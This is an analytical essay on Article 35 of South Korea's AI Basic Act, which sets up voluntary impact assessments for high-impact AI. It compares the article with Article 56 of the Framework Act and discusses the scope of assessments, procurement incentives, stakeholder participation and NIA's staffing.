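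Another example is an imaginary hiring service that scores applicants from their CVs, interviews and public social media posts. The Ministry rates the possible harm to equality and to freedom of occupation as large. As one safeguard, the company removes sex, region and religion from the scoring. The software could still mark down women for career breaks, a kind of discrimination by proxy that the Ministry warns about elsewhere in the guidelines. The company also checks results periodically for bias against minorities, which is more likely to catch this problem.

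Article 35 now also requires an assessment to reflect the characteristics of "AI-vulnerable" groups. The version in the guidelines does not include this requirement. The AI Basic Act defines these groups as people who have difficulty using AI products. Shin & Kim reported in May 2026 that the Ministry's draft decree would add job seekers, women with career breaks, farmers and others. Job seekers would therefore qualify because they may lack access to expensive AI, although rejection by a hiring tool seems the more obvious danger.

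### How many products count

The imaginary hiring service in the worked example might not be high-impact AI, because a personnel manager makes the final decision. NIA and the Ministry wrote a separate guideline for identifying high-impact AI, and it covers hiring only when the process is fully automated. The Ministry has said that few current uses qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a person ready to take over.

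This matters more than any detail of the form because it leaves Article 35 with very little to apply to for now. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that many people criticised the draft decree because they thought the definition was too narrow and the government had not used its power to add new areas. The Ministry encourages companies to assess their other AI products voluntarily, but Article 35 does not require public bodies to favour those products.

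### Article 35 beside Article 56

| | Article 56 of the Framework Act | Article 35 of the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The state or a local government | The business offering the product, or a third party it hires |
| What they assess | Intelligent information services with far-reaching effects on citizens' lives | A product or service that uses high-impact AI |
| When | Mainly once people are using the service, at no set interval | Before the business offers the product, and preferably again after a major change |
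| Interests considered | Safety, information culture, the economy, information security and daily life | People's basic rights |
| Consequence | The Minister can recommend measures | Public bodies give assessed products priority consideration |

Under Article 35, the company assesses its own product. If it uses an outside assessor, it still chooses and pays them. But the company has design documents and test results that a government assessor under Article 56 might never obtain, and it can still change the product cheaply.

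Public bodies that provide AI also count as AI businesses, so some government systems could fall under both articles. The Ministry seems to have overlooked this when it argued in the guidelines that Article 35 would barely overlap with the personal information impact assessment because the first is for private businesses and the second is for public institutions.

Article 35 gives companies that do an impact assessment preference in public purchasing, an incentive that Article 56 lacks. The British trial in Shin's review had a similar but much stronger incentive, because companies had to complete an assessment to get medical data. Under Article 35, the preference applies whatever the assessment found, so a supplier that documented a serious risk and did nothing about it could still claim priority over one that had no assessment.

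A public buyer could guard against this by asking to see the results, and the Ministry advises companies to keep their records for that purpose. Companies don't have to keep the records or publish the results, so rejected job applicants may never learn whether anyone assessed the software that scored them.

According to Shin & Kim, Article 16 of the same Act creates a competing preference by directing public bodies to give priority to AI products in general, and an industry association can certify that a product uses AI. If a school compared unassessed AI marking software with an ordinary system, Article 16 would favour the AI software. Article 35 would affect the choice only if the school could choose an assessed AI product instead.

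### Effects that one company cannot assess

Suppose ten companies sell call-centre software, and each company's customers cut 300 jobs. Each company could truthfully report a modest effect, while 3,000 people in the same occupation lost their jobs. No single company would have the figures to calculate the total.

The job losses might not appear on the form, even as ten small effects. The Ministry's guidelines list biased hiring software and platforms that label workers unfit among their examples of harm to freedom of occupation, but not redundancies caused by automation. Their list of rights also omits the right to work and the right to organise. A conscientious company could add both, since the Ministry presents the list as a reference to be updated.

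The Ministry asks companies to look beyond their immediate customers. In the hiring example, the people indirectly affected include future applicants, who may have to shape their education and online behaviour to suit the software. The example also lists vocational trainers as people the company might affect unintentionally. These effects are sensible to consider, but a vendor can do little more than guess at them, because they depend on how many other employers adopt similar tools.

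The European Union's equivalent has a similar limit. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires certain organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights before using high-risk AI, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that this requirement does not cover every cloud contract, data-centre investment or partnership between AI companies. The paper recommends tracking workload, errors, complaints and resource use after a system goes live, and giving worker representatives enough information to test the safeguards.

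To assess effects across a whole industry, the government needs evidence from many companies and from people outside them, which Article 56 allows it to collect. The AI Basic Act also has a provision on surveys, statistics and indicators, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) lists as Article 38. NIA's 2026 survey could have supplied some of the evidence on jobs, but it left out workers.

### Whether Article 56 influenced Article 35

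No known drafting document connects the two provisions, so it is safe to say only that Article 35 came after Article 56.

Chang Yeo-kyung, the digital rights advocate, gives a different origin in the interview with 김성이. Civil society groups had pressed for a human rights impact assessment during the previous parliament, but its AI bill lapsed. The next parliament merged 19 bills and passed the result in December 2024, including the groups' proposal under the plainer name "impact assessment". Chang campaigned for the idea and may give the campaign too much credit, but this account fits Article 35's focus on rights better than a link to Article 56 would.

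The models the Ministry cites in its guidelines are also foreign, namely the EU's fundamental rights assessment and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment. The Ministry promises to update the Korean procedure once the EU finishes its own template. The guidelines compare the Article 35 assessment with two other Korean assessments, but not with the one under Article 56.

One of the two closely resembles Article 56. Under the Digital Medical Products Act, the food and drug safety minister may survey and assess how the use and spread of digital medical products affect society, the economy, culture and public health. The Ministry had good reason to discuss Article 56 alongside it, if only to explain how a government study of companies' services would relate to the companies' own assessments.

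### Who should take part, and who should lead

Chang wants patients and job applicants to have a part in the assessment, to know when an organisation is using AI on them, and to be able to challenge the result. Chang counts the Act's definition of an "affected person" as a success, but the Act gives that person hardly any specific protection.

The guidelines do not guarantee affected people a part in the assessment either. Companies can write the risk scenarios with their own developers, operators and lawyers, and can consult outside experts. The Ministry mentions stakeholders' opinions only as feedback to use in the follow-up, and includes no step for collecting them. An applicant who had been through automated interviews might think of problems that the company's staff and outside experts would not.

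Chang sees the Act's biggest problem as letting hospitals and employers escape responsibility when they use somebody else's AI. In the Ministry's example, a company builds a grading service on another firm's model and sells it to a school. The company carries out the assessment, the school is only the "user", and the pupil is the affected person. But the company cannot know whether teachers will reread each essay or copy the grade.

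CCIA (2025), a US trade association for technology companies, also argued that whoever decides how and where AI is used should lead the assessment, with the developer supplying technical information. It wanted "user" to mean the final recipient of a service, not an organisation that builds AI into its own service. Those proposals could have brought the duty to assess closer to the school. CCIA had an interest in sparing the original developers, but its argument about who knows the context is good.

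Chang accepts that the Ministry is competent on security threats and technical safety, but objects that it has kept the budget and staff for impact assessments to itself and given the work to research bodies under it, shutting out the National Human Rights Commission. As evidence, Chang said the draft rules covered privacy and discrimination but neglected labour and health. The final guidelines do include a right to health, mainly as protection from physical harm, but they still neglect labour. This makes a fairly strong case for involving the Commission, although the labour ministry would also have something to contribute.

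In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양승엽 (2025) of the Korea Labor Institute makes the related criticism that the Act leans towards promoting industry and contains nothing on social security. 양 proposes giving the groups concerned seats on the national AI committee, which would give them a say in policy but not in any particular company's assessment. The amended Act's promise to involve AI-vulnerable groups in policymaking has the same limit.

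The Ministry argues for a light duty on the grounds that companies will find and fix problems themselves if the process is useful to them. It presents assessment as a way to earn trust, prepare for foreign regulation and enter overseas markets, and offers small companies advice through KISDI. This emphasis is natural for an industry-minded ministry, but commercial benefits may also be the best argument available when no company has to comply. The unfinished EU template is another reason for caution, because a compulsory Korean format might soon have needed rewriting.

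Industry groups were mostly worried about cost and uncertainty. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, told the Ministry that businesses had feared the Act's duties would hinder innovation and discourage investment. CCIA asked for enforcement to be delayed by at least six months, and preferably a year, because companies would have little time to prepare after seeing the final rules. It also wanted Korea to accept equivalent assessments done under international standards.

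They got much of this. The Ministry adopted a one-year grace period for fines and most investigations, and companies can use foreign assessments as supporting evidence, although the conditions for formal recognition have not been settled. The grace period makes no difference to Article 35, which carries no fine. The argument about burden is also weaker for Article 35 than for the Act's compulsory duties, since a company can decide how much effort to make.

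### NIA's staff for high-impact AI

KISDI is the official support body for Article 35 assessments. NIA helps at an earlier stage to determine which AI is high-impact and therefore which companies the article covers. A company unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the Minister, who has 30 days to answer and can extend the deadline once by up to 30 days.

NIA has few people working on high-impact AI. The parliamentary audit on 15 October 2026 revealed that all eight employees assigned to it also had other duties, as 최 (2026) reported in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. NIA's business plan put the work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to about 2.4 full-time staff.

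That might be enough while hardly any products qualify, but it would not be if the government widened the definition or many companies asked for a ruling at once. Kim Sun-min, the lawmaker who also criticised NIA's survey, said the rules would remain declaratory without a dedicated unit and specialists. NIA's president, Kim Hyung-chul, acknowledged that the agency had been short of staff and said it would consider adding people, but 최 reports no number or date.

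The Ministry's budget plans leave limited room for an increase. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* that the Ministry intended to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust.
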